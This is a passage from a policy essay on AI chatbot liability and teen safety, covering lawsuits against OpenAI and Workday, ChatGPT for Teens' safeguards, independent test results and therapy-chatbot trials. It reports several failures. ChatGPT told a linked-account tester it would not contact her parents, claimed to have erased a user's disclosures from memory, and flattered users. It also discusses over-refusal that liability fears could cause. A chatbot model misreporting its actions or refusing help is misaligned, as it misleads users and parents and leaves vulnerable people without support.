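Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. The Florida Attorney General alleges that tens of thousands of Florida ChatGPT users are under 13. OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". All nine suits are pending.

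A state that sues over deceptive claims has to show that the company misled consumers, but it generally does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. In that respect, its case is easier to win than the families' lawsuits. The state can seek penalties and a court order to change the product or its marketing, but a company could comply with a ruling on deception partly by making weaker claims about its product.

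### Mobley v. Workday

The main American test of a software vendor's liability for automated decisions is a hiring case. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued Workday in 2023 (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He alleges that its screening tools kept him out of more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

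Workday was not the employer for any of those jobs, so Mobley needed another way to bring it under discrimination law. Federal statutes extend an employer's duties to its agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could count as an agent if, as Mobley alleged, employers had delegated to its software the traditional task of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. She distinguished this from selling employers a spreadsheet. Mobley does not have to prove intent to discriminate if he can show that the tools disproportionately excluded a protected group without adequate justification.

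In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss further discrimination claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*), but she has not found that the software discriminated. Workday asked her in November to break up the age group and to refuse to certify wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

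Workday's arguments show how difficult such a case is to prove. According to the summary of the filings in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company says that recruiters make the decisions, that customers configure the tools differently, and that nothing shows the software scored most of the people who joined the case. It also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weak evidence of fairness, because most applications fail anyway and the rates could still differ by age. But the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over did not include it. A duty to test for bias would require someone to collect the data that such lawsuits need.

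If the agency theory succeeds, a vendor will have reason to fix a flaw that affects thousands of employers at once, and applicants will not have to sue each employer separately. Laws that put a human in charge of decisions could make it harder to hold vendors liable. Workday already relies on recruiters' decisions in its defence, and a vendor could likewise point to the human corroboration that SB 947 requires.

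The warehouse worker could use the theory only if she had a discrimination claim. She might have one if the software counted disability-related leave as idle time, but a faulty scanner harms workers of every age and race. Ordinary negligence law would not help her much, because American courts seldom award damages for purely financial loss unless the parties had a contract or a special relationship. Colorado's repealed 2024 Act would have imposed a duty of care against discrimination in such decisions, enforceable only by the attorney general.

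If a chatbot invents a precedent and the tenant loses his home, the same rule about financial loss is an obstacle to suing the developer. Even if he overcame it, he would probably have to prove that a competent defence would have won. Nippon's suit against OpenAI avoids the rule by alleging interference and abuse of process, which cover financial loss.

### Proving that a chatbot caused a death

American courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, except when a hospital, jailer or other party had taken charge of the person. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that pastors who counselled a suicidal young man had no duty to refer him to a professional. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT had not taken charge of anyone. The families can reply that *Nally* concerned a failure to refer, while they allege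 that ChatGPT made matters worse. They can also reply that OpenAI sells a product it designed.

Even with a duty, a plaintiff must show that the death would probably not have happened otherwise. Statistics alone can give the wrong result. Suppose that heavy chatbot use multiplied the risk of suicide in some group by $R$. The share of deaths among those users attributable to the chatbot would be

$$\frac{R-1}{R}.$$

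If using the chatbot raised the risk of death by half ($R = 1.5$), one third of the deaths among users would be attributable to it. No family could show from the statistics that the chatbot had more likely than not caused their child's death, so the company would pay nothing for those deaths. If use tripled the risk, every family could meet the standard, including the third whose child would have died anyway.

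Chat records can provide evidence about a particular person. Charbel Habib, who is suing over the death of his 15-year-old son Mathias, told KQED that ChatGPT had led the boy to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. Habib said the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. A jury could compare these records with what a teenager wrote and did before he began using the chatbot, although the records are better evidence of what he read than of what he would have done without the chatbot.

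The European Union's 2024 directive on product liability makes this kind of proof easier. It treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. For products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, courts may presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can rebut the presumption. The directive does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so a dismissed worker would have to sue under another law.

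### The defence that chatbot output is speech

The First Amendment limits damages awards as well as statutes. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable to two people who fell gravely ill after relying on its guide to wild mushrooms. The court ruled that product liability did not extend to the ideas in a book. A chatbot company can argue that the same should apply to its generated text. *Chiles* strengthens that argument, since the Supreme Court treated a counsellor's talk as speech.

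Conway left that question open in the Garcia case, which settled before she had to return to it. It has come up again in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, a victim's widow told the court that OpenAI could not use the First Amendment to shield its conduct. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI also argues it could not have known what the gunman planned.

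Families have a better chance when they challenge a feature that doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. A missing age check or a failure to hand the conversation to a person would be a flaw whatever the chatbot wrote. Sycophancy is harder to classify, because training produces it but it harms people through the content of the replies. Some harmful speech also lacks constitutional protection. In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down a ban on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld the ban on assisting it, even where the assistance consisted of words. If other courts drew the same line, warm agreement with a teenager's despair might be protected, but practical help with suicide would not be.

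### Defendants who cannot pay

Bankruptcy automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. Injured people then usually rank as unsecured creditors, behind lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, Disney has opened the bidding for a licence to Character.AI's technology at $20 million and is hiring much of its staff. If 20 families had claims worth $5 million each, $20 million would cover at most a fifth of the total. A buyer can often take a bankrupt company's assets free of earlier claims and keep using the technology.

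A company that can escape its debts this way has less reason to spend money on safety. Courts can also let claims proceed against suppliers, as Conway did when she kept Google in the Garcia case because the plaintiff had plausibly alleged that Google supplied part of the technology. Legislators could also require chatbot companies to carry insurance, as states require of drivers. An insurer that charged more for weak safeguards would give a company a reason to improve them before anyone was hurt, and the policy would still pay if the company failed.

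Insurers would first have to be willing to sell developers liability cover. In 2025 several American insurers sought permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, because a flaw in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. Insurers also lack long claims records for AI like those they use to price car insurance. A state could cap the insured amount and cover larger losses from a fund that every developer paid into, but a flat contribution would reward careless developers by charging them no more than careful ones.

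### Harm already done, and chatbots that refuse to talk

Supporters of liability argue that the threat of a lawsuit changes companies' behaviour before a court awards damages, which come too late for a person who has died. Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats in November 2025, while families were suing it, and OpenAI introduced parental controls within weeks of the Raine family's complaint. By December 2026, the Raines had waited more than 15 months without a ruling on whether ChatGPT was defective. Legislators and regulators were also pressing both companies when they made these changes, so the lawsuits may explain only part of them.

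Liability could also change behaviour for the worse. A company can be sued over a conversation that goes badly but earns almost nothing extra from one that keeps a teenager alive, so its cheapest response is to end any conversation that mentions suicide. The judges in *Nally* had a related worry, that a duty on pastors would deter people from seeking help. Ordinary negligence law makes refusal attractive because it generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger. A statute could correct this by counting abandonment as a harm, so that a chatbot would also breach the duty if it cut the girl off at one in the morning without connecting her to anyone.

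Companies could learn from prior testing what a liability statute requires of them. A regulator would set minimum standards for foreseeable dangers, including needless refusals, and courts would deal with failures that the tests missed. Complying with those standards would count in a company's favour in court but would not automatically defeat a claim. SB 1119 already combines company risk assessments with a right to sue for some violations.

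Combining federal approval with liability needs careful drafting, because approval can displace state lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's full premarket approval of a medical device bars most state-law claims that the device's design was unsafe. If an AI therapist passed that review, injured patients could lose much of their right to sue, while users of an untested general-purpose chatbot would keep theirs. To prevent this, Congress would have to state expressly that approval does not bar those lawsuits.

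## The case for wide access with disclosure and built-in safeguards

If fear of lawsuits leads a company to end every conversation about suicide, a teenager with nobody else to talk to loses the only help she had. Supporters of wide access argue that chatbots should be compared with the help people would otherwise get, which is often none. They think critics too often compare chatbots with a good therapist or lawyer whom most users could never have reached. Supporters would keep the tools open to the public and rely on disclosure, parental controls and safeguards built into the product.

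The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes a detailed case for children's access in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). The paper accepts that recent suicides show a need for regulation, but argues that bans would cut young people off from support available at any hour. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) also warned that restrictions could cut off "a mental health lifeline". Critics of the Illinois therapy law point to unmet need as well. According to Popular Science's *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots*, nearly half of the people who could benefit from therapy have no access to it, and the law doesn't penalise them for asking a chatbot instead.

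### Who goes without help

Ambrose cites a shortage of mental health professionals that affects more than 122 million Americans, including adults. Specialists for children are particularly scarce. Ryan McBain, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, led a 2019 study that found no child psychiatrist in 70% of American counties.

McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. Of these, 19.2% had used a chatbot for mental health advice, which would be about 8.2 million people nationwide. Among those users, 63.3% had told nobody, and 42.8% sought such advice at least monthly. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that the share using chatbots this way was 13.1% a year earlier. It also reports that 19.8% of the young people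 surveyed had received counselling from a professional, so chatbots had become about as common a source of help as counsellors.

The survey asked about seeking advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, so most of these users may never have been in crisis. Use was more common among 18- to 21-year-olds than among younger people, so the rate among 15-year-olds is probably below 19.2%. Nearly 92% of users called the advice somewhat or very helpful, but RAND cautions that they may have been responding to flattery. A commentator in NEJM Clinician called the findings "alarming" because young patients probably trust what chatbots tell them.

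The survey doesn't show how many users would otherwise have had no help. Those who had recently discussed their mental health with a physician were more likely to use a chatbot, so many users had at least some contact with a professional. Let $s$ be the share of users who would otherwise have talked to a person, $h$ the average harm of losing that conversation, and $g$ the average benefit of the chatbot to everyone else. Access does more good than harm if

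$$(1-s)\,g > s\,h, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad s < \frac{g}{g+h}.$$

If losing a human conversation does three times as much harm as a chatbot does good, access is worthwhile only if fewer than a quarter of users would have talked to someone without it. The 63.3% who told nobody could support either side. Some would have kept silent anyway, while others may have stopped looking for a person once the chatbot had calmed them. A chatbot can also turn the loss into a gain by persuading its user to talk to someone, which is why supporters emphasize referral.

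For legal help, the shortage is easier to document. The Legal Services Corporation, which distributes federal money to legal aid groups, surveyed about 5,000 adults for *The Justice Gap Report* (2022). More than half of low-income Americans doubted they could find an affordable lawyer. According to its *LSC says $2 billion needed*, low-income people got no help, or not enough, with 92% of their civil legal problems. The groups the corporation funds turn away 49% of eligible people who ask for help, and in 2026 a single person qualifies only with an income of $19,950 or less. The corporation published these figures to support a budget request, but even a much smaller gap would leave many tenants facing eviction without a lawyer.

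### What ITIF would allow and restrict

Ambrose wants operating systems to offer an opt-in "child flag", which parents would set once on a child's device. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content, without asking every adult for identification. Parents could also limit a chatbot's hours, its flattery and the rewards it uses to bring a child back. Companies would have to label paid content in a chatbot's answers and follow a crisis protocol when a user shows signs of suicidal thinking.

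She opposes age checks for everyone, legal time limits and bans on chatbots for minors. She also criticises a statutory duty of care as too vague and predicts that companies would block useful material on suicide or eating disorders to avoid lawsuits. She would not stop chatbots from giving legal, medical or financial information, because people can already search for it and should be free to have a chatbot synthesise it.

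That last argument works better for general information than for the tenant's defence. A search engine gives him pages about withheld rent, but a chatbot chooses an argument for his case and may support it with a fabricated citation. A chatbot that linked each citation to the judgment would let him check whether the case exists, and one that asked for the date on the complaint could warn him about the deadline. The warehouse worker didn't choose the software that scored her, so wide access does nothing to restrain it, but it could help her afterwards because a chatbot can draft a request for her data or for human review.

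Ambrose's own proposals limit access when the danger is greatest. She would place extra restrictions on discussions of suicide with general-purpose chatbots that have not met a standard for mental health support. She praises Utah's rule that a mental health chatbot should pose no greater risk than a licensed therapist as a model for that standard. A chatbot could pose more risk than a therapist and still be better than nothing, so the rule might withhold the help that the argument for access is meant to protect.

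The American Medical Association would instead bar chatbots from diagnosing conditions or recommending treatment without FDA review, and require any chatbot used for mental health support to recognise a crisis and respond appropriately. Under these rules, a general-purpose chatbot could still listen to the 15-year-old and help her reach a person.

### How ChatGPT for Teens works

OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17 on 18 August 2026. The company automatically places users in it if they give an age in that range or if its software estimates that they are under 18 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

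ChatGPT estimates a user's age from the topics they discuss, the times of day they are active and the age of their account, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. An adult whom the software mistakes for a teenager can send a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company. A child whom it mistakes for an adult loses protections. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report from March 2026, says the system at times took roughly 12% of minors for adults. With about 100 million under-age users a week, that would be about 12 million young people. OpenAI may have improved the system since then.

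Once the software identifies a user as a teenager, the model follows extra rules. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out four commitments: put safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, encourage teenagers to seek support from people offline, treat them neither as children nor as adults, and be transparent. The model should take particular care with self-harm, eating disorders and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. Since the August launch, the rules have also barred it from using romantic language with teenagers, encouraging emotional dependence or implying that it has feelings.

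These rules guide the model but don't guarantee any particular reply, so OpenAI adds classifiers, which are separate programs that sort text into categories such as safe and unsafe. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes how classifiers block replies that conflict with the model's safety training, with stricter settings for minors. OpenAI also trains the model to refer people who express suicidal intent to a crisis line such as 988. OpenAI acknowledged in the same article that its safeguards could weaken over a long conversation.

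OpenAI has since added "safety summaries", which *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes as short notes on earlier signs of danger. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT uses them for a limited time when a serious concern arises. If the girl talked about dying on Monday and asked about her mother's pills on Thursday, a summary could show why her question was dangerous. OpenAI reports better results in its own tests, but independent tests are a better guide to how the whole system performs.

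ChatGPT also reminds teenagers to take breaks, and parents can link their account to a child's and set quiet hours when the child can't use it. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* shows that quiet hours are off by default and memory is normally on. If California treats ChatGPT as a companion chatbot, OpenAI will have to change its memory setting and add default time limits for children there by July 2027. Someone will also have to decide whether the state's limit on memory covers safety summaries.

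Linking accounts also switches on alerts. When the software detects a possible risk of self-harm, trained reviewers examine the case before anyone contacts the parent. The parent receives a brief description of the concern by email, text message or phone notification, but no transcript. OpenAI warns that this is not real-time monitoring. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, which ends the alerts, but the parent is told if the teenager does so.

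If the girl's parents never linked their account to hers, they will get no alert. Even if they did link it, a text message may not wake them at one in the morning. In either case, her protection that night would depend on what the chatbot wrote and whether she called the number it gave her.

### Companies that keep teenagers out

Other companies have restricted access instead. Meta bars teenagers from its AI characters unless a parent approves, according to Ambrose. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in 2025. Anthropic said in December 2025 that Claude users had to be adults, and that it disabled accounts once it confirmed they belonged to minors.

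Excluding minors makes sense when a company has not made its product safe for children, and the company avoids having to design a separate version. It also removes a temptation for minors to form a relationship with a fictional character. But a teenager can claim to be 18, and if the company believes her, she gets the adult product without parental controls. She might also move to a less careful service. So a company that excludes minors still needs a crisis protocol that works when a user is younger than the age on the account.

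### How many alerts would be right

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that only 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That figure covers users of all ages, so the rate among teenagers could be higher or lower.

Suppose it applies to 1,000,000 teenagers, so that 1,500 are at acute risk. A detector that catches 90% of them finds 1,350 and misses 150. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500, it raises 9,985 false alarms. The share of flags that are right is

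$$\frac{1{,}350}{1{,}350+9{,}985}\approx 12\%.$$

Cutting the false-flag rate to 0.1% would raise that share to about 57%. A company could instead keep the first detector and have people review its flags. The table's last column assumes reviewers confirm 95% of real cases and dismiss 95% of false alarms.

| Per 1,000,000 teenagers | 1% wrongly flagged | 0.1% wrongly flagged | 1% wrongly flagged, then human review |
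|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases found | 1,350 | 1,350 | about 1,283 |
| Real cases missed | 150 | 150 | about 217 |
| False alarms | 9,985 | about 1,000 | about 499 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 12% | 57% | 72% |

Reviewers would make the alerts more accurate but miss 67 more teenagers in danger. At ten minutes per flag, reviewing 11,335 flags would take nearly 1,900 hours, or a week's work for about 47 people. For 100 million teenagers, the company would need about 4,700 reviewers. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) described its reviewers as "a small team", so the company presumably sends them far fewer cases, either because its detector is stricter or because it reviews only linked accounts.

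False alarms also accumulate. If the detector checked every teenager weekly and its mistakes were independent, then over a year a 1% false-flag rate would lead to about 41% of teenagers who were never in crisis being flagged at least once. At a 0.1% rate, about 5% would be. Real mistakes would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as a teenager who writes dark fiction, so fewer families would receive false alarms, but some would receive several.

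OpenAI accepts some false alarms because it thinks alerting a parent is better than staying silent, which is reasonable if the parent responds with a calm question. But even a better detector can't alert a parent who has no linked account. If a quarter of the 1,500 teenagers at risk had linked accounts, a detector that caught 90% of them would lead to alerts for only about 340, even if reviewers confirmed every case.

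### When home is the danger

A correct alert can also do harm. A teenager may be suicidal because a parent beats her, or because she fears what her family will do if they learn she is gay. Even if the alert mentions only a "serious self-harm concern", the parent learns that she has been confiding in someone. The parent can then take her phone, read the conversation and punish her for it. She may not confide in a chatbot or a counsellor again.

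If an alert would put one in ten of the 1,350 correctly identified teenagers in danger at home, that would be 135 people, almost as many as the detector missed. The number would be lower if teenagers with abusive parents refused to link accounts, as some may, but a controlling parent can insist on it.

Ambrose raises a similar concern about the CHATBOT Act, a federal bill that she says would collect logs of children's conversations. She points out that some parents don't have their children's interests at heart and that older teenagers need privacy to explore who they are. Reason reports that another bill, the original CHAT Act of 2025, would have required companies to inform parents immediately when a child expressed suicidal ideation. Suicidal ideation includes passing thoughts of death as well as plans, so that rule would have exposed many more teenagers than one limited to acute danger.

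A counsellor would usually ask about home before deciding whom to call. A chatbot could do the same, and SB 1119 requires something close to this because it allows an alert only where it doesn't risk serious harm to the child. If the girl said she was afraid of her father, reviewers could contact a crisis service instead of him. Letting her choose a trusted adult in advance would be better. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was exploring emergency contacts for teenagers, but its Trusted Contact feature is for adults, and a teenager can link to only one parent or guardian. Ambrose also wants Congress to require AI companions in therapist-like roles to report abuse, which could bring in child protection workers when the parent is the danger.

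### Engagement, ignored warnings and safeguards that disappear

Critics doubt that companies will design products that encourage teenagers to leave. In *Kids’ AI Chatbot Legislation Must Treat Both the Causes and Symptoms*, Weiner (2026) argues that only strong privacy law and large penalties for injuring children will change companies' business models. A study by the consumer group Public Citizen, cited in The American Prospect (2026), found that some companies use data from chatbot conversations to design advertising aimed at young people and to make users more reliant on the chatbots.

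OpenAI replies that its goal "isn't to hold people's attention", and it shows no advertisements on accounts it believes belong to minors. That removes one direct way to profit from long conversations, but the company still benefits if a devoted teenager becomes a paying adult. Revenue and users' wellbeing can also conflict, as they did over OpenAI's plan for an erotic "Adult Mode". According to The Decoder, Sam Altman suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue, while the company's wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the plan. OpenAI told them it would go ahead, then postponed the launch indefinitely in March 2026.

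Ambrose's defence of sycophancy is weaker. She cites a study in *Science* in which users preferred sycophantic models even when the advice was bad, and concludes that people want affirming language in a safe system. But the same finding is a reason to worry about flattery. She would let parents restrict it, which helps only if they know their child uses the chatbot and change its settings.

Disclosure has a similar limit. Ambrose acknowledges that most users ignore warning labels and that children often don't understand them. The girl would learn nothing new from a notice that ChatGPT is an AI system, and the tenant couldn't work out which of his citations is invented from a warning that it makes mistakes. Disclosure is more useful when it reaches people who can compare products or demand changes. OpenAI has begun publishing results from its tests of how models respond to under-18s. California's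 SB 243 requires companies to report each year how many crisis referrals their companion chatbots issue, although that count doesn't show how many people called.

Companies can also withdraw whatever they provide voluntarily. America First Policy Institute's *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* argues that companies lack the incentive to build effective parental controls. It recommends that Congress require regular disclosures about child safety and accounts that let parents monitor their children's use. Ambrose prefers shared industry standards, which can change faster than a statute but bind only the companies that adopt them.

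Consumer protection law offers some protection, because a company that advertises a safeguard after removing it may be deceiving its customers. But the company could avoid that charge by announcing the change, perhaps in an update that few parents read. Legislators could keep access open and still require companies to notify a regulator, and parents with linked accounts directly, before weakening a safeguard for children.

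## How chatbots perform with distressed teenagers

Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois and Nevada therapy laws, accepts that not everyone who feels sad needs a therapist. But he called offering a suicidal person a chatbot because therapists are scarce "such a privileged position" (Newsday, 2025). Nicholas Jacobson, the clinical psychologist whose Dartmouth lab developed Therabot, worries about strict bans because he thinks the existing system "is really failing folks".

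Hillman's objection is about how often chatbots fail people in danger, which researchers usually test by posing as patients. Jacobson's objection is about whether people do better with a chatbot than without one, which requires a trial. The tests often involve invented teenagers, and nearly all trials of current chatbots involve adults, so neither kind of evidence quite applies to the 15-year-old.

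### ChatGPT before and after its teen version

The most detailed recent test is Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published in October. Its testers ran a set of prompts on ChatGPT in July and early August, then repeated it on the same kinds of accounts after OpenAI launched the teen version on 18 August. They ran more than 4,000 prompts in all. The set included 390 different prompts about mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of those called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific professional or a general medical service.

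| Share of replies to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical service | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of these | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

After the launch, 26% of ChatGPT's replies named no resource, up from 23% before. Common Sense Media reports the later figure as missing more than one in four warranted referrals. The increase is about six prompts and could easily be due to chance. The fall in hotline referrals is less likely to be due to chance, but the teen settings may not have caused it, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds.

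The miss rate also overstates how often ChatGPT left the user with nobody to turn to. Since 94% of replies mentioned a trusted adult, at least three-quarters of the replies that named no resource must have mentioned one. That suggestion is much less helpful to a teenager who is afraid of her parents than to one who can wake them for help.

Common Sense Media sets a stricter standard for five severe harms, which it calls Red Lines. It expects a chatbot to recognise at least 95% of the prompts that warrant a referral. ChatGPT fell short on suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and impaired reality, which covers psychosis and mania. For suicide and self-harm, it named some resource 88% of the time in both rounds. At that rate, a chatbot would almost certainly fail at least once in 300 conversations.

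ChatGPT asked questions far less often after the launch, which may be the most worrying change. Nearly every reply to the 201 prompts had contained a question, usually to check whether the user was safe, but afterwards only 13% did. Without the answers, a chatbot has less information for judging how urgent the danger is. Replies also became about half as long but harder to read, with the reading level on matched prompts rising from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade.

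ChatGPT also handled confidentiality badly. It told a tester that it would not contact her parents, even though the account was linked to a parent and had alerts switched on. On another account, a tester described symptoms of psychosis, then said she had been joking and asked ChatGPT to forget what she had said. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory, though it still recommended talking to an adult.

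Several safeguards worked. ChatGPT generally did not provide methods of self-harm, plans for restricting food or help with hiding self-harm, and it refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play. Clinicians judged much of its advice sound, and the hotlines it named were current. The share of replies about substance use that named a hotline rose from 4% to 58%. But ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource in 27 of 30 replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) where the psychiatrists thought none was needed, and teenagers who see these resources that often may stop reading them.

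### The missing alerts and OpenAI's reply

To test parental alerts, the testers created more than a dozen new teenage accounts and linked each to a parent account. They held conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour, all of which included explicit statements about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. No parent account received an alert.

Accounts that testers had used for weeks produced only four alerts. Before the launch, one arrived three hours after the first serious disclosure and another three days after. After the launch, two arrived within an hour. Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. It contrasts this with mental health apps designed for teenagers, where similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes.

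OpenAI objected that Common Sense Media's accounts may not have finished linking. It told the Associated Press that "the bulk of their testing" may have ended before the parental controls were active (ABC News, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). OpenAI told Common Sense Media that linking takes about three hours, but added this to its help pages only afterwards. Common Sense Media found that some of its accounts had been linked for longer than that and others had not.

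If so, alerts failed on at least some accounts where they should have worked, but nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many. The inference about conversation history is weaker, because the accounts that produced alerts were paid ones that testers had used for weeks, while those that produced none were free and new. Something other than history could explain the difference. A three-hour delay is itself a problem for a parent who links the accounts one evening because she is already frightened.

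Testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds for seven days and repeatedly said they were 13, but never got the teen version. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's objections that its age prediction can take up to two weeks and deliberately requires several signals. OpenAI also says users get some extra protection while they wait. A week-long test can't show that the system would never have worked, but two weeks is a long time for a child in crisis to have weaker safeguards.

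OpenAI also says that, in its own larger dataset, ChatGPT displayed hotlines to under-18s more often during the period of the tests. This is compatible with Common Sense Media's result, because the count can rise when more teenagers mention suicide or when the chatbot offers hotlines to people who don't need them. To answer the criticism, OpenAI would have to publish how often ChatGPT gave a referral when clinicians thought it should.

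Industry partly funds the Common Sense Media institute that ran the tests. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) discloses this and asserts complete editorial independence, and ABC News names OpenAI among the funders. The money gives the institute a reason to be lenient towards OpenAI, yet the institute gave ChatGPT its worst rating and asked the company to keep teenagers off it. The method has more serious weaknesses. The institute did not measure whether its scorers agreed with one another, and it ran all the tests from the San Francisco area. It also did not compare ChatGPT with the help teenagers would otherwise have had, so its "unacceptable" rating can't show that they would be better off without the chatbot.

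### Trials with adults

Jacobson's team trained Therabot on therapy conversations they had written. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau randomly assigned 210 adults to use Therabot or join a waiting list. The participants had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four.

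Psychologists often express a treatment's benefit as an effect size, the gap between two groups divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The published trial gives effect sizes of about 0.85 to 0.90 for depression, 0.79 to 0.84 for anxiety and 0.63 to 0.82 for concerns about eating and weight.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by 51% on average among people with depression who used the chatbot Therabot. Their scores improved by 7.9 points on a 27-point scale after eight weeks, compared with 4.2 points for people on the waiting list. About half of the fall would therefore probably have happened without the chatbot. Jacobson compares the results with the best outpatient therapy, but nobody in the trial was assigned to a therapist. Heinz and colleagues recommend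 that future trials compare Therabot with therapy of similar length.

Staff monitored every exchange. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, some of which gave medical advice. At that rate, a service with 100,000 similar patients would need about 14,000 safety interventions over the same period. Michael Heinz, who led the study, concluded that no generative AI system is "ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health".

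In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani (2026) tested a commercial system called Kai on 995 distressed university students aged 18 to 35, who used Kai, attended group therapy in person or stayed on a waiting list for 12 weeks. ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* reports that Kai reduced anxiety by 2.17 points more than group therapy and 2.15 points more than waiting. These differences are almost the same, so group therapy did no more for anxiety than waiting did, and outperforming it doesn't show that Kai could match a good therapist.

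For depression, Kai did better than waiting but no better than group therapy, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*. Students rated their own symptoms, and about 35% of each group had dropped out by the three-month follow-up. Shoshani is also the company's chief psychologist (ConsultantLive, 2026). A human support team is on call at all hours, and the software alerts the team to signs of acute distress (EurekAlert!, 2026).

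In a smaller trial, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot has to be built for therapy to help. They assigned 147 adults to a therapy app called ChatMind, to ordinary ChatGPT or to no treatment. After three weeks, both chatbots had reduced depression on one scale, with effect sizes of 0.47 for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT. Neither made a significant difference on a second depression scale, on anxiety or on wellbeing.

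ChatMind did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure. But the trial was too small to detect anything except a large difference. Only 39% of the people given ChatMind completed every session, compared with 62% of those given ChatGPT. The participants were not in psychiatric treatment, and the version of ChatGPT they used, based mainly on GPT-4o, is now several generations old.

The maker of Ash, the app that withdrew from Illinois, has published a pilot study without a comparison group. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 adults with at least moderate symptoms for up to a year. Depression fell sharply on average within ten weeks, but the researchers classed 57% of users as not responding. Some of the others would have recovered anyway, since people often start using such an app when they feel at their worst.

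Results from other studies are mixed. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pools trials of chatbots that teach people to question distressing thoughts. The chatbots reduced depression with an effect size of 0.40 across ten trials with 1,301 participants, but had almost no effect on anxiety across eight trials with 1,161 participants. Yesil (2026), in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, reports that giving new and expectant mothers a generative chatbot reduced neither anxiety nor depression over a year. Chatbots seem likely to relieve some adults' depression for a few weeks, but it is unclear whether the benefit lasts.

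### The few trials with young people

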